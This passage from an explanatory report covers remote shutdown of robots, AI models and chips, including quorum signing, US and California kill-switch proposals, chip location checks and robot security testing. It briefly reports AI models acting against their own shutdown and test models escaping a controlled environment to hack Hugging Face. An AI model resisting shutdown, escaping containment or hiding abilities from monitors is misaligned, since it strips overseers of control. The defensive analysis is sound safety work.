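In a statement from the House Select Committee on China, the GUARD Act's main sponsor, John Moolenaar, says Chinese robots "contain backdoors". The flaws in Unitree's robots did give outsiders access, but they do not by themselves show that the maker intended to use them.

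These restrictions make it harder for a foreign government to gain control of robots that Americans have not yet bought. They do not limit who can disable robots already in use, and American-made robots can have shared passwords too. They also would not have helped in Austin, where the suspect was a former employee of the dealership. Owners still need to set their own limits on who can disable their robots.

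### Limits on what one person can do

Separation of roles means no single person can carry out every step of a harmful action. For a fleet of robots, one person might request a long-term shutdown and another approve it, while a third manages the accounts and a fourth reviews the logs. A small company may not have four suitable people, but it can still stop anyone from approving their own request or editing the log of their own actions.

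A cap limits how many machines one person can disable in a given time. If each login at the Austin dealership had been limited to disabling five cars a day, disabling 100 would have taken 20 days. The owner should not rely on the operator's console to enforce the cap, because an intruder can bypass the console. Separate keys for each site provide a firmer limit, since a key for one warehouse cannot stop trucks in another. An owner may need to stop a whole fleet that an intruder has taken over, so several people acting together should be able to lift the cap.

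Commands that are not urgent, such as disabling a car over a missed payment or retiring a robot, can be delayed by a day and still do as much good. During the delay, the system notifies several people, any of whom can put the command on hold. If five people receive the notice and each has a 50% chance of spotting a false command, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. This assumes that they check independently. The real chance is lower if they get many notices, because people who get twenty a day soon stop reading them.

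Alarms on unusual use would probably have helped most in Austin. Suppose the dealership normally disabled an average of two cars a day, each independently of the others. It would then disable ten or more in one day by chance only about once in 59 years. An alarm set at ten would almost never go off falsely, and would have alerted the manager before the intruder had disabled a tenth of the cars he eventually did. The alarm system could also have checked each command against the payment records and flagged customers who were up to date.

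The alarm has to go to someone other than the person using the account. Each robot should also report which account ordered it to stop, so that staff do not mistake sabotage for a fault.

### Requiring several people to agree

For the most dangerous commands, such as disabling a whole fleet, the owner can require approval from a quorum, a set number of people out of a larger group. Each person who approves signs the command with their own private key. Every robot stores the matching public keys and carries out the command only if it receives enough valid signatures from different people. The robots check the signatures themselves because an intruder who controlled the fleet management service could skip a check made only there.

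Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls any one key holder, through theft, bribery or threats, and a 10% chance that the holder is unreachable when the owner needs them. With a single key holder, there is a 1% chance of misuse and a 10% chance that the robot can't be disabled when needed.

With a rule of three out of five, an attacker needs at least three holders. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so if the holders are independent, the chance that exactly three are compromised is

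10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² = 0.0000098

Adding the much smaller chances for four and five gives 0.00099%, or about 1 in 100,000. The same method gives a 0.86% chance that at least three holders are unreachable, in which case the owner fails to act. The rule makes both errors rarer, as a third stop channel did for the warehouse truck.

| Approvals needed | Misuse | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 10% |
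| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 41% |

Requiring all five signatures is a poor choice because a single signer who can't be reached, such as someone on a flight, can block the command to disable. Requiring only two of the five suits an owner who worries more about failing to stop a fleet than about sabotage.

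A compromised holder can also refuse to sign a genuine command. Counting these holders as unavailable too raises the chance of failing to act under the three-of-five rule from 0.9% to about 1.1%, which is still far lower than with one person.

The owner can give the supplier one of the five keys. The supplier can then propose an urgent recall and provide one of the three required signatures, but it can't disable the fleet unless two of the owner's people also sign.

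### How a shared login defeats the quorum

The figures for three of five depend on the holders being independent. Many companies use one login service for all their staff, and an administrator of that service can reset anyone's password. If the five holders unlock their keys through that service, an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can sign as all of them.

If the chance of that is also 1%, the chance of misuse is slightly more than 1%. This is about a thousand times higher than the quorum was meant to achieve and no better than with a single key holder. If the service is down 2% of the time, the chance of failing to act rises from 0.9% to about 2.8%.

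Shared software can have the same effect even when the keys are separate. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve large transfers. The thieves had tampered with the web page the approvers used, so that it showed a routine transfer while the approvers signed a different one. An intruder could similarly show five key holders a request to stop one truck and collect their signatures for stopping all 500.

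Each holder should therefore keep the key on a separate device that does not depend on the company's login service and has a screen showing what the holder is about to sign. It also helps if the holders do not all report to the same manager, who could pressure them into signing. Before a fleet-wide shutdown, the holders can phone each other to confirm that the request is real.

### Why an emergency stop needs no quorum

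If collecting three signatures takes two minutes, a truck moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 180 metres before it starts to brake. Nobody should need a second person's consent to stop a machine that is about to crush someone, so one operator must be able to stop one truck remotely, just as anyone beside it can by pressing its stop button.

This makes misuse more likely but keeps the damage small. If 20 operators can each stop a truck and each has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls at least one is about 18%. A false stop costs about $50 in the earlier example, so a cap of five trucks an hour limits the loss to about $250 an hour until someone notices. Stopping a whole fleet can block roads or halt deliveries across a city, which justifies the extra wait.

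For a company with 500 warehouse trucks at ten sites, the rules might be:

| Command | Who must agree | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one truck | Anyone at the truck, or one operator | None |
| Stop more than five trucks in an hour | One operator and the shift supervisor | None |
| Stop every truck at one site | One person at a locked switch on the site, or two supervisors remotely | None |
| Stop every truck at all sites | Three of five key holders | None |
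| Disable a truck permanently | Two people, one of them from the site | One day |
| Change the key holders or these limits | Four of five key holders | Three days |

The last row needs the strictest rule because someone who can replace the key holders can give every other command in the table. The delay gives the existing holders time to object. But three days is too long to wait if a key has been stolen, so any two holders should be able to suspend that key at once. Replacing it should still follow the slower procedure.

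These rules suit trucks that are safe when stopped. For driverless taxis, the command one operator can give without approval should make the car pull over.

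## Disabling AI models and AI chips remotely

The questions of who may disable machines, and how many they may disable at once, also arise for AI models and the chips they run on. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. To offer a model as a service, a company loads the weights onto specialised chips in a data centre, and customers send requests over the internet. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running code or making payments.

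A hosted model is easier to stop than a robot in one respect, because it has no body that can fall over or block a road. But stopping only the intended target is harder, because one model may serve millions of customers and one agent may be able to use several models.

### Who can switch off what

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sort shutdowns by the level at which they act. Each level has an owner with technical control over it, who is not necessarily the model's developer. For a typical hosted model, the levels might look like this:

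| What to switch off | Who can do it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's access | The developer or the cloud company that sells the service | The customer's software, using another model |
| An agent's credentials (its passwords and keys for other systems) | The company running the agent, or the owners of those systems | The agent, along with any access it gained in other ways |
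| A hosted model | The developer and any cloud company hosting it | Other models, and copies held elsewhere |
| A data centre | Its operator, or the companies supplying its power and network | Copies in other data centres |
| A chip | Its owner, or the maker if the design allows it | All other chips |

Before ordering a shutdown, officials or managers therefore need to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. Feldgoise and colleagues add that officials or managers need a way to check that the measure worked.

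Cutting the power to one building is simple, as Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND points out in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, but it may not stop the model. Developers spread their systems over many data centres, with backups that preserve the work during an outage, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). A switch in the developer's own software is usually better because it can stop the model in every building at once.

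Disabling a model may not stop an agent that uses it. The program that connects a model to its tools, called a harness, can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness cut off from one company's model can switch to another's. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping such an agent. He may be right about a guarantee, but cancelling agents' credentials should stop many of them from doing further damage, whichever model they use. It would not help against an agent that has broken in through a security flaw.

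Developers cannot remotely disable copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded to their own computers, because they have no connection to those copies. The same is true of stolen weights. A cloud company can stop hosting a copy if it finds one, but stopping a copy on a private machine requires access to that machine. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that a remote shutdown of a local device also works only if the user has not removed the shutdown function.

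Some tests have found models acting against their own shutdown, Semafor reports, so the switch should be somewhere the model cannot change it.

### Slowing down before shutting down

A developer can respond to a misbehaving model in stages, as a robot can when it loses its link:

1. Throttle the model, so that it answers fewer requests a minute.
2. Cut off its tools, so that it can still answer questions but cannot run code or make payments.
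3. Suspend the accounts involved in the incident.
4. Move customers to an earlier version or a backup system.
5. Suspend the model for everyone until staff understand the problem.
6. Shut it down.

Throttling mainly gives staff more time to react. If the developer cuts an agent from 1,000 actions an hour to 50, staff have 20 times as long to react to each one. But a single action could delete a database, so cutting off the agent's tools is safer when it has access to anything valuable. Reverting to an earlier version helps only if that version does not have the same fault.

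The later steps can harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. A hospital may use the model to sort urgent messages, and a robot that gets its plans from the model needs a safe state to enter if the plans stop. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns that companies could lose whole workflows overnight and advises them not to depend on one provider. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, recommends listing every process that uses a model and preparing fallbacks for the most important ones.

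A fallback that works for one company may fail if everybody needs it at once. Suppose one developer handles 40% of all requests, and its competitors handle the other 60% and could handle a fifth more than they do now. If the first developer shuts down, the competitors can take on another 12% of all requests. The remaining 28% go unanswered, however well each customer has prepared.

Many companies could not stop their own agents quickly either. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data security products, so it has an interest in the result, but the figure was well above the 60% the company had forecast.

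### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced the American developer Anthropic to suspend two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although neither had escaped human control. According to Mondaq, officials feared that attackers could use Mythos to find and exploit security flaws in other organisations' computers.

The government used an export control order, a tool for keeping sensitive technology from foreigners. It told Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not distinguish these users from Americans, so it cut off everybody. British customers lost access without warning. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* dates the controls to 12 June and their removal to 30 June. Access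 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

The order covered only some customers, but Anthropic's controls were not precise enough to cut off only those customers. A developer that can block a single country, account or tool is more likely to be able to obey an order without shutting down the rest. Restrictions based on nationality are especially hard to apply, because a developer can seldom verify a user's nationality from their account.

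Mondaq, a legal commentary site, calls the legal grounds for such shutdowns muddled and fragmented. The suspension showed that the US government can already disable a model worldwide by sending a letter, without a law written for that purpose.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would create such a law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if its training used more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company behind it offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to keep the ability to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

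The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps through the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that officials would get no direct access to its servers.

Press accounts differ on when the government could act. Tom's Hardware writes of a deployed model that causes catastrophic harm, while Anadolu includes systems that only pose a risk of it. Under the bill, the secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of the following outside structured testing:

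- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, such as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A risk alone is therefore not enough, but nobody has to be hurt. The last ground is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a coding assistant that deletes a test because it cannot pass it. The main limit is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

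The bill may also not cover the incident that prompted it. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its security tests had broken out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill exempts structured testing and applies to systems offered to outsiders. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but the model's unreleased status would still be an obstacle to applying the bill.

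A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. Complying would be cheaper than paying the maximum fine for a model that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, but a model that earns more than $7.3 billion a year would bring in more than that fine each day.

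The secretary would have to report every order to Congress and check that the company had carried it out. These protections against abuse are useful, but they come after the shutdown. The two officials whom the secretary would have to consult could not veto an order, so one person would decide, without the quorum approval that suits a fleet-wide robot shutdown.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has no clause on authenticating orders. A forged letter could work, because the company must act "as soon as practicable" and faces heavy fines for refusing. The department could prevent this by digitally signing orders that specify the model, the action and an expiry time, and by having the company confirm each order through a known contact. The bill also does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown or protect the switch from their own staff. The rules that CISA would write after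 the bill passed could add all of these requirements.

By late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power could apply before release, which the AI Kill Switch Act probably would not.

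### The AI Emergency Button Act

Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have an off switch, but the developer would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy wants the switch in case a model escapes effective human control.

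Without a government order, officials have no order to abuse, outsiders have none to forge, and companies have none to appeal. But the public also has no protection if a developer refuses to act. An intruder or employee could still misuse the company's own switch, and Anews mentions no requirement to test or secure it.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. He feared that such an open-ended rule could cover search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. Eight days later Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name.

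### California's order and report

California has so far only asked for recommendations on shutting down AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, two years after vetoing a bill that would have required shutdown mechanisms. Mills (2026), in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, reports that the order gave state agencies two months to recommend emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models. The order itself did not give anyone the power to shut a model down.

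Newsom released the resulting report on 18 November. It proposes letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The company would therefore get the first chance to act, whereas the federal bill lets the secretary step in at once.

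The report's testing requirements are stronger than those in either federal proposal. Developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Licensed auditors would test models against state standards, and the state might assign the auditors. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel a soft pressure to stay on good terms with the developers who hire them. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, compared with 15 days under the federal bill.

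Neither the announcement nor CalMatters describes a way to appeal, a precise definition of an emergency or a check against forged orders. Legislators would have to settle these points in a bill, which they could not propose until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably be the one to sign or veto it.

Congress could still limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Broadband Breakfast reports that a November summary from one of the bill's sponsors describes a version that would instead keep state laws that protect people better, though no bill text had followed.

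### The dispute over a government shutdown power

The best argument for letting the government shut down AI models is that a company may hesitate to switch off one that earns it millions of dollars a day. Lieu argues that agents now act on their own, so the government needs clear authority and a clear process for stopping them. The June suspension supports his case for a clear process. An order under his bill would at least require a defined incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. But the bill would leave the government's export powers in place, so officials could still use those when they found them more convenient.

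Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls such a law "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also expects companies to do only the minimum the government requires instead of competing on safety. His objection about speed is persuasive for an attack that lasts minutes, when only the company's own staff can react in time, but weaker for one that lasts days.

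In the Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Nguyen and his colleague Derek Bambauer go further and say that the bills are inspired by science fiction. Nguyen's best evidence is his point about harnesses, since a shutdown order to one company would not stop the agent from using another company's model. Open-weight models widen this gap. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that his bill, as written, does not affect them, according to an article on his office's website. Such gaps limit what a shutdown can achieve, but they are a poor reason for a developer not to have a switch for the models it controls.

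In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2026) criticises the proposals because it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names the official and the possible actions, so the criticism applies mainly to its broad definition of lost control. The criticism is more serious for California's report, which is not yet a bill. The Act's high thresholds only partly address Paul's worry about medical software. They exclude a small prescription tool, but if the tool runs on a large company's model, shutting down that model also disables the tool.

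Requiring developers to have a tested shutdown switch is easier to justify than letting the government order its use. The switch is useful no matter who decides when to use it, and the main burden is building it and keeping it secure. A government power to order shutdowns also requires authenticated orders, a second approval and a quick review by someone other than the official who gave the order. The AI Kill Switch Act does not yet include any of these safeguards.

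### Checking where a chip is

Switching off a chip remotely could stop models that no developer can reach, including stolen ones, but current interest in the idea comes mostly from concern about smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, particularly to China, and officials can rarely tell where a chip goes after its first sale. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024.

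One remedy is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A signal has to travel from the server to the chip and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 km of the server. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there takes at least 17 milliseconds. In practice it takes longer, since light is about a third slower in optical fibre.

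A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply may be in Hong Kong or may be near the server on a congested network. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. If each reply independently has a 70% chance of being delayed by congestion, the chance that 20 in a row are slow is 0.08%, although real congestion often lasts long enough to delay all 20.

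A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so relaying the messages through a computer in Singapore does not make a chip in Hong Kong look closer to the server. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in a computer near the server. It is also too imprecise to show which building a chip is in, or which side of a nearby border it is on.

### Chips that need a licence to run

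A location check produces a report but does not disable a missing chip. To make that possible, a designer could build chips that need a licence to run, signed by the maker or a regulator. A chip would slow down or stop once its licence expired, so the issuer could disable a smuggled chip by not renewing the licence, without having to send the chip a command.

The chip needs a reliable way to tell when a licence has run out, such as a trusted clock or a counter of operations that nobody can set back. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a chip performs about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days of constant work, so a licence for that number would last at least 90 days.

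As with a robot's heartbeat, a shorter time limit stops smuggled chips sooner, but it also stops more legitimate chips when the licence service fails. Suppose licences last 90 days and each chip renews when 30 days remain. If the issuer stops renewing a smuggled chip's licence, the chip runs for another 30 to 90 days, depending on when it last renewed, or 60 on average. If a fault or an attack takes the licence service down, no legitimate chip stops for the first 30 days, but a quarter of them have stopped after 45 days. With one-day licences, a smuggled chip stops within a day, but so does every other chip if the service is down that long.

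### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objection

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group followed with a House version. As introduced, the bill would bar the export of advanced AI chips that lack a mechanism for verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or that someone had tampered with the mechanism.

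The bill told the government to study further measures, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. Some critics describe this as an order to build in a remote stop. Their concern has some basis, since the measures could include disabling chips, but the bill required only a study of them. Congress may change these terms. In early December 2026, it had not yet published the joint text of the yearly defence bill, so it was not known whether that bill would include location checks.

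Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, opposes any built-in disabling function. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that such a function would help hackers, because anyone who finds a weakness built in for one government can exploit it. He compared it with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the United States promoted in the 1990s and abandoned after researchers found flaws in it. He did not object to features like remote phone wiping, because the owner chooses to use them.

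Nvidia also has a commercial reason to say this. Chinese regulators had questioned the company about suspected backdoors days earlier, and foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can switch off. Still, two cases involving robot makers support Reber's argument. Yarbo's permanent remote access and the password shared by every Hookii mower were meant for the manufacturers' own use, but each exposed the company's whole fleet.

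How far his argument applies depends on the mechanism:

| Mechanism | What an attacker who controls the central service or key can do | What an attacker who blocks messages can do |
|---|---|---|
| Location check that only reports | Falsify where chips are | Make chips look missing |
| Expiring licence | Keep smuggled chips running, or refuse renewals | Stop legitimate chips once their licences run out |
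| Remote stop command | Stop every chip at once | Keep a smuggled chip running |

Reber's objection is strongest against a remote stop command. If a thief used one to stop a million chips that rent for $2 an hour, a week's stoppage would cost $336 million in lost rent alone. Expiring licences reduce this danger because someone who steals the signing key cannot cancel licences that chips already hold, so the owners have weeks to notice that renewals are failing. A command for cancelling licences early would remove that advantage.

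The objection applies much less to a location check that cannot disable chips. Nvidia itself has developed optional software that can use reply times to estimate where a chip is, Reuters reported in December 2025. The main reason to make such a check compulsory is that smugglers would not install it voluntarily. Exporters and officials could then investigate missing chips and refuse further sales to their buyers. A compulsory check would still need well-protected keys and limits on who may see the results, because a list of every advanced chip's location would be valuable to spies and saboteurs.

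## Testing the protections and meeting the legal requirements

The owner of a robot has to test whether its authentication, safe states and limits on who may stop a fleet work. Under stricter legal requirements that apply from 20 January 2027, new industrial robots sold in the European Union will have to withstand foreseeable attacks that could endanger people, and their makers will have to document how they achieved this.

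### A test plan for the warehouse truck

The tests below are listed roughly in order of increasing cost and disruption. The owner should fix the problems each test reveals before starting the next, because correcting a diagram costs much less than recovering a stopped fleet. Someone other than the designer should run the tests, since designers tend to test the cases they have already thought of.

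| Test | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design review | How many links have a protection and evidence that it works | Any link that can move or stop the truck and has neither |
| 2. Search for flaws in software and hardware | The flaws, and how many trucks each one reaches | Any route from the network to the motors or the safety controller without a valid login |
| 3. Forged and replayed commands | Invalid commands obeyed and genuine ones refused | One invalid command obeyed, or more refused stops than the owner can accept |
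| 4. Link loss at the worst moment | Time and distance until the truck reaches its safe state | A blocked exit, a dropped load, or a truck that starts by itself when the link returns |
| 5. Interference in a shielded room | The strength of interference that breaks the link | A link that breaks earlier than planned, or a truck that drives on after the timeout |
| 6. Insider drill | Trucks disabled before someone suspends the account | A command that exceeds the cap, or no alarm |
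| 7. Staged fleet stop and restart | Time until the last truck stands still, and until all are working again | A truck that misses the stop, or moves before staff have checked it |

A software update can change how a truck checks commands or reacts to a lost link, so the owner should repeat tests 3 and 4 after every update.

### Reviewing the design and taking a robot apart

In the design review, the tester goes through the threat list and asks for evidence of each protection. If the maker claims that the emergency stop does not depend on the main computer, the evidence is a wiring diagram, which the tester can compare with a real truck.

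The quality of such evidence varies a lot. Sabouri rated defences for four-legged robots on the usual nine-point scale of technical maturity, where 9 means proven in regular use. Protections for the communication link scored 7 to 9, but most defences for the robot's cameras and the operator's equipment scored only 3 to 5, meaning they have had little testing outside the laboratory. Of the roughly 130 sources Sabouri surveyed, only 15 included tests on a four-legged robot. A buyer should therefore ask whether the maker has tested a defence on the model for sale.

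The search for flaws starts with the software. The tester lists the services open on the network, tries default passwords and uses fuzzing, which means sending large numbers of malformed messages to see whether any program crashes or misbehaves. The truck's drive wheels should be off the floor during these tests, because a misbehaving program may start the motors.

Some weaknesses are visible only inside the robot. In his doctoral thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) recommends teardown, taking a robot apart to learn which components it contains and how they connect. His group took apart two Universal Robots arms, the UR3 and the newer UR3e, and the MiR-100 transport robot. The UR3e took three hours and the MiR-100 about four hours and 20 minutes, so a teardown is practical for an owner with a spare robot.

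The older arm's safety board used a general-purpose microcontroller, and the chip maker's own documents seemed to disagree on whether it was suitable for safety functions. The newer arm used a chip that engineers often choose for those functions, which Mayoral-Vilches considered much more reliable. The newer arm also had its safety and control electronics on one circuit board, while the older arm had them on two. A tester who finds both on one board should check whether software on the main computer can affect the safety electronics.

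The MiR-100 is a clearer example of what a teardown can add. Its main computer and safety controller were both connected to the same wireless access point, and the safety controller had a default password that let an intruder disable safety features. Anyone who reached the robot's internal network could therefore attack the controller meant to stop the robot when everything else failed.

Over two years the group found more than 100 flaws in the three robots, and 17 of them received new CVE numbers. One flaw was that Universal Robots' Dashboard Server accepted remote commands without a login. In 2026 a researcher at Claroty found a more serious flaw in the same service, so parts of a maker's system that have had flaws before are worth testing again.

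The group also installed an ordinary hardware firewall inside the MiR-100, between the main computer and the safety controller. This blocked one of the flaws without changing the maker's software, which is useful because about half of known robot flaws have no confirmed fix. But a firewall that delays or drops a genuine safety message can cause a missed stop, so the owner must repeat the stop tests after installing one.

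The three robots came from two makers owned by the same American company, Teradyne. Mayoral-Vilches's own firm, Alias Robotics, paid for part of the research. The flaws are public and other people can check them, but they are weaker evidence about robots from other makers.

### Testing commands, lost links and interference

In the forged-command test, the tester sends the truck a series of commands, each wrong in one way. One names a different truck, one has expired, one repeats an old counter value, and one has an altered action. The tester then repeats the series after a battery change and after restoring a backup, because either may reset the counter. The truck should reject every faulty command and still obey a genuine stop sent between them.

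A tester learns little from a link-loss test by cutting the link at random. If a truck spends two seconds of every ten-minute trip passing through a fire door, a random cut has a 1 in 300 chance of catching it there, and 100 random cuts have a 72% chance of never catching it there. A better test triggers the cut when the truck reaches a chosen position. Other bad moments to lose the link include lifting a load, driving on a ramp, meeting another truck and installing an update.

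According to Sabouri, a delay of 50 milliseconds on stairs can make a four-legged robot put its foot down too late and fall. A 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres per second has about as much energy as a 15 kg weight after falling 1.5 metres. Testers should therefore hang the robot from a safety line and keep people off the stairs.

Interference tests need more preparation because many countries, including the United States, prohibit using jammers in the open. Testers can use a shielded room, whose metal walls keep the signals inside, but they should still ask the radio regulator whether the test needs a permit. A cheaper method is to connect the two radios by cable and feed the interference into the cable, so almost none of it escapes.

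In a small room, the tester can imitate distance with an attenuator, a part that weakens a signal by a known amount. Under the signal loss assumed earlier for a space with obstacles, moving the access point from 4 to 40 metres away weakens its signal by 30 dB. The tester sets the attenuator to 30 dB, raises the interference step by step and notes when the link breaks. The truck must then reach its safe state within the planned time. The test should include interference on all of the truck's radio bands at once, which Barajas and colleagues left out of their experiment with two networks.

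### Drills for insiders and whole fleets

In an insider drill, a trusted employee with written permission tries to misuse a valid login. The employee tries to stop more trucks than the cap allows, approve their own request, delete the record and log in with a former employee's account. A few trucks in a closed area receive the commands, while the rest of the fleet keeps working. Only the people who supervise the drill should know about it in advance, because the drill also measures how quickly the others react.

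If the cap is five trucks an hour and staff take three hours to suspend the account, the insider can disable 15 trucks. The owner should decide beforehand how many disabled trucks would count as a failure. Staff also fail the drill if they notice the stopped trucks but report a technical fault, as happened at the car dealership in Austin.

The last test stops one truck, then five, then every truck at one site outside working hours. Observers note where each truck stops, because trucks that stop safely one at a time can block an exit or each other when they all stop together. The test also shows whether the fleet management service can handle every truck reconnecting at once.

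Restarting deserves as much attention, since staff have to inspect and reset every truck by hand. An owner who has promised customers that deliveries will resume within an hour should check whether the staff on duty can restart the trucks in that time. As California's report proposes for AI models, the owner should demonstrate that a stop works rather than assume it does.

### The Athena stop test

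Published measurements of remote stops are rare. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a rescue robot of the same name from the Technical University of Darmstadt, with a remote stop whose parts cost less than €90. The robot weighs 50 kg, moves on tracks and can drive at 1.5 metres per second, the same speed as the warehouse truck in the earlier examples.

The stop uses run permission, which means the robot can run only while it keeps receiving messages from a handheld unit. The unit sends its state about 20 times a second over two short-range radio methods, Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-NOW, and about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower method with a longer range. If none of the three delivers a message for 300 milliseconds, a separate circuit board on the robot cuts the power to the motors. Stop buttons on the robot's arm are wired to cut the power even if the board's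 processor fails.

The team switched the stop 1,000 times in each of five settings and measured the delay:

| Setting | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance at 1.5 m/s in the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ms | 29 ms | 4 cm |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ms | 113 ms | 17 cm |
| Through a glass door, 12 m | 8 ms | 62 ms | 9 cm |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ms | 128 ms | 19 cm |
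| Clear view, 12 m, LoRa only | 249 ms | 268 ms | 40 cm |

These are good results for such a cheap device. The longest delays matter more than the averages, because the safety of a person in front of the robot depends on a single stop. Behind the pillar, the longest delay was 14 times the average.

However, Fabian and colleagues timed how long the robot took to regain power after a release, not how long it took to lose power after a stop. Leftover voltage and the 300-millisecond cut-off would have distorted a stop measurement, and they argue that a stop message travels as fast as a release message. That is reasonable for the radio link, but the figures are not stopping times because they leave out the time for the voltage to fall and the robot to come to rest.

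The team did not time the 300-millisecond cut-off, although it is the part that matters most during jamming. If it works as designed, someone who jams all three radio methods just as the operator presses the button can delay the stop by at most 300 milliseconds, or 45 centimetres of travel. The trials included no jamming or forged messages, so they did not test how the system performs under attack.

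They also do not show how often the robot would stop unnecessarily. With only LoRa working, two lost messages in a row leave a gap of about 333 milliseconds, which triggers the cut-off. If each message had an independent 5% chance of being lost, the robot would stop unnecessarily about 77 times an hour.

### What a thousand clean trials prove

Fabian and colleagues report no missed switches. That does not mean the stop never fails, since a rare fault can easily stay hidden for 1,000 trials. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the trials leave plausible at 95% confidence:

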